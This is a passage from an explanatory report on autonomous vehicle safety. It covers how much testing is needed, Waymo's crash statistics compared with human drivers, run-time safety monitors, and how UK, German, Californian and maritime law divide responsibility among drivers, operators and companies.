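Strong earlier evidence cuts the distance by three-quarters, while weak evidence makes it longer than in the RAND calculation. But the method cannot support a claim that the vehicle is safer than its engineering goal, no matter how far it drives. The engineers also have to justify their 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that much of it could come from a simple safety system that does not use machine learning, because engineers can check such a system by established methods.

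Having an operator can also shorten the tests. Suppose the target is one accident per 100 million miles, which would take 300 million miles to test directly. The vehicle meets this target if the machine makes at most one dangerous error per million miles and the operator misses at most one error in 100. Three million miles without a dangerous error would support the first figure at 95% confidence, and an operator catching all of 300 staged errors would support the second.

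This works only if the operator's lapses are independent of the machine's errors. In thick fog, the cameras and the operator may miss the same lorry. People also watch less closely as the machine improves, so the engineers would have to repeat the 300 trials with operators who had become used to the better machine.

### What 270 million miles settle

In September 2026, Waymo reported that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June. That is close to the RAND figure, but the RAND test allows no deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a local news report, describes a death listed in the federal crash records. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell, and died after a passing car hit the rider and drove off.

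The human death rate counts deaths regardless of fault, so leaving this one out would bias the comparison, even though few people would blame the robotaxi for it. With one death on record, reaching the same level of confidence would take about 435 million miles. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

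The mileage gives much stronger evidence about injuries, because they are more common. Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 such crashes instead of 1,026, a gap far too large to be chance. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction is 95%, or about 3 instead of 58. These crashes are so few that, allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be between about 85% and 99%.

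The bigger uncertainty is the human benchmark, which the company estimates itself. Clubic reports that this estimate includes a 32% correction for unreported injury crashes. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports the general result. It found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, although the robotaxis' overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than human drivers'.

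These results also come from a narrow range of conditions. About two-thirds of the miles up to March 2026 were in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Waymo's figures. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that the comparison excludes motorways, that these cities get almost no snow, and that the analysis cannot adjust for the time of day. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that the institute's president, David Harkey, said the current data collection system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

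None of these miles tested persistent autonomy, because people were always available to help, charge and repair the cars. The record is good evidence of how the cars drive, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how a vehicle would operate by itself for a month.

### When the vehicle or its surroundings change

Evidence from testing applies to the vehicle and location that engineers tested. Waymo's fleet has changed during its 270 million miles, and the company is now preparing a sixth-generation system on a new model of car.

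Zhao and colleagues calculated how much driving an update might require. Suppose the old version drove 69 million miles without a death, which was enough for 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as a human driver. If the engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, far more than the old version did. This is because the strong evidence from before the road tests applied only to the old version, and the new version has only a rather doubtful comparison with it.

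A change of surroundings also makes earlier safety evidence less useful. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, with nothing else changed. Even if engineers are 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace only about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether the two seasons are comparable.

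Cars with drivers also receive updates, but the operator catches some of a new version's errors while the evidence builds up. When vehicles have no operator, a company can release the update to a few of them first, and to more as the record grows. This limits the harm if the first claims of safety turn out to be wrong. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes research on this practice, known as "confidence bootstrapping". A fleet may then have several versions in use at once, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes, and engineers have to revise and approve the safety case after each change.

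Updating a vehicle during its mission makes it harder to assure, because the update changes the vehicle after engineers have tested it. This problem doesn't arise if nobody updates the vehicle. It is worse if the vehicle keeps learning by itself, because after a few weeks it is no longer quite the one the engineers tested.

### Faults that nobody notices

A faulty airbag can go unnoticed for years, until the car crashes. Backup equipment on any vehicle can fail in the same way, and the usual protection is for someone to test it regularly.

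Suppose an underwater vehicle has an emergency weight that it drops to float to the surface, and the release mechanism fails without warning once every 10,000 hours on average. If technicians test the mechanism before every 8-hour mission, the chance that it is broken at a random moment in the mission is about 0.04%. If the vehicle is away for 30 days and nobody can test it, the average chance is 3.5%, almost 90 times higher, and by the last day it is nearly 7%.

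A vehicle can test some of its backups, for example by running a spare thruster for a few seconds, but it cannot test the release of a weight it can drop only once. Two sensors that check each other also offer less protection if marine growth slowly covers both.

This step depends more directly on mission length than the other four, and it is in addition to the failures that end missions early. A robotaxi that staff inspect every day largely avoids it.

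### Building a safety case

A safety case divides one broad claim, such as "this vehicle will not injure a diver", into smaller claims until engineers have evidence for each. One might be that the vehicle detects a diver within 10 metres, and another that it can stop within 3. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe four standards that road-vehicle engineers use:

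- ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems.
- ISO 21448 covers harm without a fault, such as when low sun dazzles a camera that is working as designed.
- ISO/PAS 8800 extends both to parts that use artificial intelligence.
- UL 4600 gives a structure for examining the evidence behind a safety case for an autonomous product.

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises, and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. A frequent and potentially fatal hazard is rated B if the driver can easily control it, but D, the rating that requires the most rigorous work, if nobody can take control.

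UL 4600 lists many topics that the safety case must address, such as maintenance and what happens when the vehicle leaves its operational design domain, but it does not prescribe a design or set a pass mark. This flexibility suits vehicles as different as taxis and delivery robots, but it also means that a poor argument can follow the right structure. Spotting such an argument depends largely on whether the assessors are independent and willing to look for gaps.

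The certification of autonomous systems in general is less settled. *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) found that most existing standards contain little about autonomy or uncertainty. It proposes dividing an autonomous system into three layers and certifying each separately. The lowest layer contains reactions, such as holding a depth. The middle layer contains explicit rules, such as keeping 5 metres from divers. The top layer contains principles for situations in which the rules conflict or do not apply, such as putting a diver's safety before the equipment.

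Engineers can test the reactions much as they would test an autopilot, and can check the rules by mathematical proof. The principles are the hardest to certify because they are meant for situations that nobody listed in advance. They also matter most in persistent autonomy, since in the other modes the operator can decide what to do in those situations. Fisher and colleagues add that a certifier sometimes needs to know why a system acted. For example, speeding is a defect if the car has the wrong speed limit, but may not be if the car speeds briefly to avoid a crash.

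### Checking software that learns

Engineers can check ordinary software against the specification it was written to meet. A neural network that recognises valves learns from examples instead, and nobody can inspect its millions of parameters and tell what it will do with a new image.

The University of York's guidance, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), deals with the learned component in six stages. Engineers define the component's role in the vehicle's safety, turn that role into measurable requirements, check that the training data suit them, train the model, verify it on separate data, and test it inside the vehicle. For the valve robot, a requirement might be to measure a handle's angle to within 5 degrees in 99.9% of images, including those taken in murky water. Each stage adds a part of the safety case. The method makes assumptions about the data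 explicit, but it cannot guarantee that the data include what the vehicle will meet in its fourth week.

Formal verification can give stronger guarantees than testing for simpler software. It uses mathematics to show that a program has a given property in every state it can reach, whereas a test covers only the states that come up. A controller with 20 yes-or-no variables has about a million states, and a computer can check them all. A camera image has far too many possible values to check them all.

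Engineers often separate out a small part of the system they can verify. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a robot that inspects a room containing radioactive material. An ordinary control system drives the robot, while a separate software agent checks that the robot obeys its safety rules and corrects it if it doesn't. The engineers formally verified only the agent. Their safety case assumes that the robot has a detailed map of the inspection points and that radiation in the room stays stable. The proof does not cover what happens if either assumption is wrong.

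The regulators at the workshop also wanted both simulation and physical tests. A simulator can run a thousand tests with jammed valves overnight, which no test tank could do. But it contains only what its programmers thought to include, so physical tests are needed to check whether the simulated water and valves behave like real ones.

### Monitors that take over from the main system

A run-time monitor works while the vehicle is operating. Salako and Muhammad describe a design with a "doer" that plans the vehicle's movements, a "checker" that examines each plan, and a fallback that takes over if the checker rejects a plan and brings the vehicle to a minimal-risk condition. The checker and fallback can be simple enough to verify even when the doer is a complicated learned system.

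The checker does the job that the operator does in shared autonomy, and the same formula applies. If the checker catches 99% of dangerous plans, the vehicle has one-hundredth as many accidents as the doer would by itself. The formula again requires the two to fail independently, and a checker that relies on the doer's cameras will miss hazards that those cameras cannot detect. This is why the regulators at the Manchester workshop wanted tests to show that the AI and the safety system are independent.

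A monitor can fail by missing a danger or by stepping in when there is none. In an illustration by Salako and Muhammad, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, two of each kind. If the log records only "four failures", an assessor cannot tell how many dangers the monitor missed. Salako and Muhammad show that even cautious assumptions about the missing detail can make the software look safer than it is. Some entries are also hard to judge because, once the monitor has made the car brake, nobody can observe whether it would have crashed. Engineers have to reconstruct that in simulation.

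A monitor's usefulness is also limited by the fallback it can switch to. A simple controller can bring the pier robot to the surface, but a fallback that can guide a vehicle out from under an ice shelf is nearly as complicated as the system it replaces.

### One hazard in three modes

When the underwater vehicle closes valves on a seabed panel, a sudden current can push it into the panel and damage a pipe. If such a push happens once in every 100 valve operations, and the owner will accept one damaging collision in every 10,000 operations, the person or system responding can fail at most once in every 100 pushes.

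| | Manual control | Shared autonomy | Persistent autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what responds | The pilot | The vehicle, then the pilot if the vehicle fails | The vehicle, then its monitor |
| What the safety case has to show | The pilot notices the drift on the video and backs away in time | The vehicle corrects most drifts, and a pilot who has only been watching catches the rest | The vehicle and its monitor succeed 99 times in 100, right up to the last day |
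| Main evidence | Pilot training, simulator sessions, measurements of delay | Tests of the vehicle, and tests of pilots after long periods of watching | Simulation, tank and sea trials, proof of the monitor, trials with worn and dirty equipment |
| Weakest point | Tiredness, or a lost picture | Attention after hours without a problem | Causes of drift that nobody tested, and sensors that have deteriorated |

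About 300 staged pushes without a collision would support the 99% figure at 95% confidence, whether a pilot or a machine is in control. The persistent vehicle may be the easiest to test for this one hazard, because a team can run it in a tank for days without the boredom or anticipation that could affect a pilot's results.

Persistent autonomy is harder to assure because the 300 trials do not cover every situation the vehicle might meet. A pilot who can handle a current can probably also handle a loose rope or a curious seal, but a machine's success with currents is much weaker evidence that it will cope with the rope. The trials also have to represent a vehicle that has been in the water for a month, so engineers must either age the equipment artificially or wait for it to age.

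### Can anyone certify attention?

The table also suggests the best argument against the claim, which is that shared autonomy is harder to assure because its safety depends on a person's attention. Examiners can certify that a driver has the skill to take over, but not that the driver will be watching the road when the car makes a mistake, perhaps months after the last one.

The operator's catch rate can also change, so engineers cannot rely on measuring it once. Suppose a company improves its machine so that dangerous errors fall from one in 10,000 miles to one in 100,000. If drivers then relax and catch only 90% of errors instead of 99%, there is still one accident every million miles. The evidence that the machine improved is correct, but the car is no safer. Unlike a driver, a run-time monitor does not become complacent, and engineers can test it a million times under the same conditions.

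This objection is convincing for SAE Level 2 cars, which rely on the driver to notice failures that trigger no alarm. It is weaker when the machine would be safe enough alone, because the safety case then does not have to depend on the operator's attention, provided that the operator cannot easily make things worse. But designers usually keep an operator because the machine is not yet good enough, so many safety cases will have to depend on the operator's attention even though nobody can guarantee it.

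Safety is also harder to assure when a vehicle can do more harm. An ocean glider typically weighs about 60 kg and moves at around 0.3 metres per second, so it has less than 3 joules of kinetic energy. A 1.5-tonne car at 50 km/h has about 145,000 joules and drives among pedestrians. Although the glider can run unattended for months, its owners can much more easily show that it is unlikely to hurt anyone. When a failure rate as high as one in 1,000 miles is acceptable, Zhao and colleagues' method requires fewer than 1,000 miles of testing, given strong earlier evidence.

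Persistent autonomy is harder to assure than attended operation only when the vehicle, task and surroundings are the same in both cases. Without an operator who catches most errors and causes few, the machine must meet a much higher standard, and hidden faults have more time to build up when it is left alone for longer. This does not hold if the operator rarely pays attention, and it does not mean that every persistent vehicle is harder to assure than every attended one.

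The difficulty also depends on what the owner wants to be assured of. A glider's owner can be confident that it will not injure anyone, but not that it will finish a mission of several months.

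## What does the law require of the operator in each mode?

A driver who steers a car is responsible for nearly everything it does on the road. As the car takes over more of the driving, the law shifts this responsibility to a company, which must get the vehicle approved, deal with problems and report them. The shift is smaller at sea because a ship must have a master even when nobody is on board.

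Four sets of rules show how this works, but they are not equally binding:

- **United Kingdom:** UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) became law in May 2024, but its approval scheme was not yet in force in the official text of that July. In June 2025, the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.
- **Germany:** The Road Traffic Act has covered cars that ask the driver to take over since 2017, and driverless vehicles since 2021. A separate ordinance has allowed remote driving since December 2025, as a five-year trial.
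- **California:** The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, which California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the same day.
- **Shipping:** The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) invites governments to apply it from 1 July 2026, but the code is not mandatory.

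The table gives the main duties under each. The UK entries describe the Act as it will work once the whole scheme is in force.

| Mode and place | Who needs a licence | Who must pay attention | Who must respond to a request | Who answers for an offence or crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control from the seat (UK, Germany, California) | Driver | Driver | No request arises | Driver |
| Remote driving (Germany, California) | Remote driver, who also needs a permit in California | Remote driver | No request arises | Remote driver |
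| Shared autonomy, SAE Level 2 (UK, Germany, California) | Driver | Driver, at all times | Driver | Driver |
| SAE Level 3, UK | Person in the driving seat | Nobody has to watch the road | Person in the driving seat | Company for how the car drives, but the person after an unanswered request |
| SAE Level 3, Germany | Driver | Driver, who may look away but must stay receptive | Driver | Driver for their own mistakes |
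| Driverless, UK | Operating company | Operating company | Operating company | Company, though an insurer pays victims first |
| Driverless, Germany | Technical supervisor | Technical supervisor, when the vehicle signals | Technical supervisor | Supervisor for their own mistakes |
| Driverless, California | Company needs a permit, remote assistants a driver's licence | Company | Company's remote staff | Company receives traffic notices, and ordinary injury law settles damages |
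| Autonomous or remotely operated ship | Master and remote operators | Whoever keeps the watch, on board or ashore | Crew and remote operators | Master for safe operation, and other maritime law settles damages |

In Germany, the vehicle's keeper (the person or company that runs it) must also compensate victims in every mode, usually without proof of fault.

### From driver to company

The driver's duties do not pass to a company just because the driver is outside the car. The German ordinance treats a remote driver as the driver. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that California requires a dedicated permit for remote drivers but only a valid driver's licence for remote assistants, because assistants do not perform the driving task. The DMV originally proposed a permit for both.

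At Level 2 the driver also keeps every duty. Under the UK Act, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A Level 2 car fails this test because its driver must monitor it. A robotaxi would also fail if someone in an operations centre had to watch its cameras, ready to stop it, so a company cannot make an unsafe vehicle count as self-driving by hiring remote supervisors.

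Once a car passes the test, the person in the driving seat may become a "user-in-charge", who is in a position to control the car but is not controlling it. UK Parliament's *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), the part of the Act on offences, gives this person immunity for the way the car drives, so they commit no offence if it runs a red light. But the law still treats them as the driver for other purposes, so they need a licence and must be fit to drive. They also remain responsible for unpaid tolls, where they leave the car, and switching the system on when the car is obviously in a dangerous state.

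German law requires more of the driver than the UK Act does. The driver may look away from the road, but must take over without delay when the system issues a request or when obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer handle the driving. Under the UK Act, the user loses immunity after failing to respond to a request, but not for missing a warning sign. The German duty could prevent some crashes that the system fails to predict. But it is hard for a court to judge what should have been obvious to a driver who was allowed to look away.

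When nobody on board is in charge, the UK Act splits the duties between two roles. The "authorised self-driving entity" must make sure the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test, and a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems during each journey. Both must be of good repute and financially sound. Anyone who uses a vehicle on the road with no driver and no such oversight faces up to two years in prison, or up to life if the vehicle kills someone.

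Germany instead requires a person, called the technical supervisor, who must be able to switch off the vehicle's self-driving system and approve manoeuvres it proposes, but does not have to watch the vehicle constantly. A 2022 ordinance required the supervisor to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, and a driving licence. It also required the vehicle's keeper to check it every day before it starts work.

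None of these rules provides for persistent autonomy in the strict sense. Each requires a person or company to be on call, and a required daily check means a vehicle can't be left alone for a month. The IMO's code, which covers only cargo ships, requires every ship to have a human master with the means to intervene. It does not apply to underwater gliders, which do run alone for months.

### What the company must prove and report

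Before a company can take over the driver's duties, it must persuade a regulator that the vehicle can drive safely. In the UK, the vehicle must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than average human driving, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. The government must set out the principles it will use to judge safety, and cannot approve any vehicle until Parliament has accepted them.

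California also requires a company to test on the road, first with a safety driver and then without one, covering 50,000 miles in each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to Fredly (2026) in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. These distances can reveal obvious faults, but they are too short to measure safety. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so an average driver has about a 96% chance of covering 50,000 miles without a reported injury.

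The UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted an international regulation for approving automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation requires the manufacturer to present a safety case and run a safety management system. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules, lists it as number 185, covering cars, buses and lorries. A parallel set of rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, followed by monitoring and reports after the vehicle goes on sale. Both concern the approval of vehicles, so national law still determines who has committed a traffic offence.

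After approval, a company in California must still report collisions, system failures, hard braking, distance driven and immobilised vehicles. According to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*, the DMV can respond by limiting the size of a fleet, or where, how fast and in what weather it drives. If a company's remote staff cannot keep up with requests for help, a limit on fleet size would address the problem directly.

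Some of California's rules address a problem seen in the San Francisco blackout, when emergency dispatchers struggled to get an answer from Waymo. Companies must now answer first responders within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, and officials can tell them to keep vehicles out of an emergency area. A quick answer will help only if the person who answers can get the vehicle moved. Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* gives 1 July 2026 as the start date for the emergency-response duties.

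Police officers used to have no one to ticket when a driverless car committed a traffic offence. Since 1 July 2026, officers in California have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Philip Koopman told ABC7 News that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large company, and that what matters is what happens as a result. Repeated notices could have more effect than a fine if the DMV uses them as grounds to restrict a fleet.

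The UK Act similarly allows the government to suspend or withdraw a vehicle's approval after a single traffic infraction, but does not require it to. The Act requires only an "acceptably low risk" of infractions, so it allows for some. Because one approval can cover every vehicle of a type, a suspension could take a whole fleet off the road, whereas a court that bans a human driver removes one person.

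### A driver who does not take over

Suppose a car on a British motorway asks its user-in-charge to take over before some roadworks, but the user is asleep. Under the Act, the following should happen:

1. The car issues a "transition demand" that any lawful user can perceive, including users with disabilities.
2. A transition period begins. The Act sets no number of seconds, but the period must be long enough for the user to prepare and take control. Meanwhile, the car has to keep driving safely and legally, and the user still has immunity.
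3. The period ends and the car gives a further alert. The user loses immunity for offences that take place from then on.
4. The car has to deal safely with the lack of a response, for instance by pulling over.

After the third step, the law treats the sleeping user as a driver who did nothing, not as one who chose everything the car did. If the car then breaches the fourth requirement, for example by stopping in a fast lane when it could have reached the hard shoulder, the user has immunity for a resulting offence.

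The vehicle is therefore the final fallback, even in a mode that relies on a person to take over. This is close to Zilberstein's idea of a strong system, which stays safe until the person acts. The user may still be prosecuted for failing to act, but the company cannot design the car assuming that the user will always respond.

Users who claim immunity in court must prove that they were in charge at the time and that the transition period had not ended. If they claim that the car failed to cope when they did not respond to a request to take over, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Either argument is likely to depend on the car's records. German law requires cars of this kind to record when control passes between the driver and the system, and when the system asks the driver to take over.

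Even if the driver responds, the car may hand over control too late for anyone to prevent a crash, such as just before it hits a queue of traffic. The UK immunity still covers the results of what the car did earlier, unless the driver's own conduct after taking over also contributes and falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

Regulators have yet to settle in practice how long the transition period should be, and this is the weak point. Some drivers take many times longer than others to respond, so a period based on the average would leave willing but slow drivers without immunity. A long period protects them, but the car must then be able to keep driving safely for longer after recognising that it needs help.

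These rules determine who can be convicted. An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If an automated car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim therefore does not have to wait for a court to decide whether the sleeping user or the manufacturer was at fault.

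### Bad advice from a remote assistant

A remote assistant can contribute to an offence without driving the vehicle. For example, a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information.

In California, the assistant would probably not count as the driver, because the vehicle performed the driving task. The notice would go to the manufacturer, and the DMV could demand further information about risky behaviour. The child's family could sue the company under ordinary injury law, either for its employee's negligence or for a defect in the vehicle. They might be able to make both claims, since a wrong answer and a vehicle that acts on it can both cause the same crash.

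German law deals with this case more directly. If a vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it proposes a manoeuvre and the technical supervisor decides whether to approve it. The vehicle must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor orders. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse it and move to a minimal-risk condition. A crash after bad advice therefore suggests that both the supervisor's judgement and the vehicle's check failed, although the check offers little protection when the supervisor is wrong about what a sign means. The keeper must compensate the victims, up to a total of €10 million for deaths and injuries in one event, and must carry insurance that also covers the supervisor. The supervisor is liable only for their own fault.

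In the UK, an assistant would have neither the duties nor the immunity of a user-in-charge, because Parliament restricted that role to someone in the vehicle. The licensed operator has general responsibility for responding to problems, so the regulator would look first at how the company trained and supervised its staff. The assistant might also have committed an offence, depending on what they did. The Act defines control as control of the vehicle's motion, so answering a question would not count as control.

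The boundary is less clear when the help includes moving the vehicle. Someone in California who steered a stuck vehicle remotely, as Tesla's staff can, would probably be a remote driver and need the permit. Waymo's emergency tool for moving a vehicle onto the hard shoulder is harder to classify, because the person decides that the vehicle should move but has little control over how it moves. If the law counted every such prompt as driving, companies might leave vehicles in live traffic lanes to avoid the extra duties.

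### One master, several ships

The IMO's Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) Code lets a ship's master work from a remote operations centre on land. The master remains responsible for safe operation at all times, whether a person or a computer is steering, and must approve the voyage plan before the ship uses it. Command can pass from one master to another during a voyage, but a ship can have only one master at a time. If anyone is on board, the master must be on board too.

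The code's manning rules do not limit how many empty ships one master can have. They leave the decision to the flag state, the country where the ship is registered, and give it several ways to keep the number down:

- The centre needs a separate certificate and a separate minimum-staffing document for each ship it operates.
- A centre that runs several ships must have a joint plan for watchkeeping, which every flag state involved has to approve.
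- When a centre approved for one ship adds a second, the authorities may need to review the assumptions behind the first approval.
- In an emergency, dedicated operators, including the master, must be able to take control of the ship until it is over.

The last of these is the hardest to satisfy when several ships share a master. Suppose one person commands five ships that are at sea all year, and once every 1,000 hours each ship has a problem that needs the master's full attention for three hours. That makes about 44 problems a year. While the master deals with one, there is a 1.2% chance that another ship will have a problem too, so two problems would overlap about once every two years.

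This assumes that the problems are unrelated. A storm or a failure at the operations centre could affect all five ships at once, and the code requires the centre to treat abnormal conditions on more than one ship as an alarm. The centre could hand one ship to a second master, but the code requires that a new master have time to establish situation awareness and become familiar with the ship before accepting command, so a centre that relies on such handovers needs a spare master who already knows the ships.

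The code also expects remote operators to always be "able and prepared" to take over from the automated functions, without risk to the task. Research on takeovers gives little reason to think anyone can guarantee this after hours of watching, even though the operator of a ship in open water usually has minutes rather than seconds to take over. The code does require ample time and information for a takeover, and a predefined fallback state for when the ship can no longer operate within its limits.

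Remote operators must meet at least the qualification standard that the international convention on seafarers' training sets for the equivalent work on board, and must have extra training in remote operation. How the convention's watchkeeping rules should apply ashore is less settled. According to the main text of IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, a government may treat the remote centre as an extension of the ship's bridge, but one delegation objected that nobody has enough experience of such centres to decide this.

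The committee also decided against separate rules on which duties a master may delegate, at least for now. It plans to collect evidence from ships that use the code, adopt a mandatory version in 2030 and bring it into force in 2032. Several delegations called that timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. Until then, the number of ships one master may command will depend largely on where the ships are registered.

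## Which mode has the better safety record, and which should a designer choose?

On city streets, driverless taxis are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while insurers have found little evidence that supervised driver assistance prevents crashes. Both findings are about road vehicles, because ships, underwater vehicles and rovers have no crash statistics on a similar scale.

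The findings also compare products rather than modes. Nobody has published a trial in which the same car drives the same streets with a supervising driver and then without one. A designer can use the crash figures to judge particular systems, but needs other grounds for choosing a mode.

### The record of driverless taxis

Waymo has by far the most evidence. It compared the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven without a driver by June 2026 with human driving in the same five areas, excluding freeways.

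| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The approximate intervals here follow from Waymo's crash counts. They allow for chance in those counts but not for errors in the human benchmark.

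The improvement varies greatly by type of crash. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, while human drivers would have had 404 over the same distance. Crashes that injured pedestrians fell from 93 to 7. Rear-end crashes with injuries fell by only 48%, from 169 to 88, and make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The reduction in rear-end crashes is probably smaller because an autonomous car can avoid running a red light but can do little to stop another driver from hitting it from behind.

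Waymo's researchers published an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Waymo reports similar results from it, including 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions. Peer review gives some assurance about the method, which the newer figures also use, but the analysis is still not independent of Waymo.

Insurance claims provide a partial check. A study of 25 million driverless miles by Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with drivers of recent cars, so newer brakes and other equipment explain little of the difference.

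### The record of supervised driver assistance

In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Highway Loss Data Institute published studies of Nissan and BMW cars that can steer and control their speed at the same time. They found no convincing evidence that this partial automation prevented crashes beyond those that simpler safety features already prevented. The institutes knew which cars had the equipment, but not whether it was on at the time of a crash, so they could have missed a small benefit or harm.

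One of those simpler features is automatic emergency braking, which leaves the driver in manual control. According to Waymo, it halves rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes. That amounts to roughly an eighth fewer crashes overall.

For the second quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.69 million miles with Autopilot, its supervised driving system, on and one per 963,000 miles in Teslas without it on. The company counted crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or another restraint.

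Part of this sevenfold gap comes from where people use Autopilot. Suppose the system has no effect on safety, and drivers crash on average once per 2 million miles on motorways and once per 500,000 miles in town. If 90% of the miles driven with the system are on motorways, but only 30% of the miles driven without it are, there will be one crash per 1.54 million miles with the system and one per 645,000 without it, so the system will appear to make driving more than twice as safe.

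Drivers also tend to switch such systems off when conditions become difficult. If a driver steers away from a hazard in time, the avoided crash counts in the system's favour. Tesla's figures therefore measure a driver and a machine working together in conditions the driver chose, and we can't tell from them how the machine would perform alone.

There is even less evidence on the safety of Tesla's driverless cars. The company began its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car who could stop it, so those early miles were not fully driverless. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that federal regulators opened an investigation into the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built taxi, one day after its launch in Austin. An investigation does not establish a fault, and the service is too new for a comparison like the one for Waymo.

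### How the comparison can mislead

The RAND report used a national rate for human drivers of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. That is 0.77 per million, only slightly above Waymo's 0.67, which at first sight seems to contradict Waymo's result.

But the two rates measure different things. The national rate includes motorways and quiet rural roads, which have fewer crashes per mile than busy city streets. It also counts injured people, while Waymo's benchmark counts vehicles involved in injury crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi company records a crash for each of its own vehicles, so the fair comparison is with the rate of crashed vehicles.

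Without Waymo's 32% correction for unreported injury crashes, the human benchmark would be about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. Location affects the benchmark more than this correction does. Waymo's estimate for human drivers is 6.71 in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix, while its own rate is similar in the two cities (0.67 and 0.56). Waymo would be no safer than the average driver overall only if its benchmark were more than five times too high.

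Waymo has also used simulations to compare its system with a sober, attentive driver, a higher standard than the average driver. But nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so there is no crash rate for them.

Three features of the data limit what the table covers:

- **Contact:** Waymo counts only crashes in which its vehicle was hit or hit something, in line with police records. If a robotaxi stops suddenly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the crash is not in the comparison. An ambulance stuck behind a robotaxi isn't either.
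- **Severity:** Waymo relies on police reports to classify serious crashes, and sets a case aside as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. Three more serious crashes would reduce the 95% improvement to about 90%.
- **Software:** The totals combine every version of the system since driverless service began. A new version could be worse without changing them much.

The results also depend on Waymo's remote assistants, who were available throughout. They belong to the whole service, not to the cars alone.

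Raw crash counts are also misleading when a fleet is growing, because they can rise even as the crash rate falls. The Los Angeles Times reports that crashes involving Waymo vehicles in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, although its own analysis found that crashes per million miles were falling.

Deaths are still too rare to compare separately, as the RAND calculation would suggest. Waymo has instead simulated its system in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results give some reason to expect fewer deaths, but the simulation covers only crashes that human drivers had, and an automated system may cause different kinds.

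### California's freeway ban

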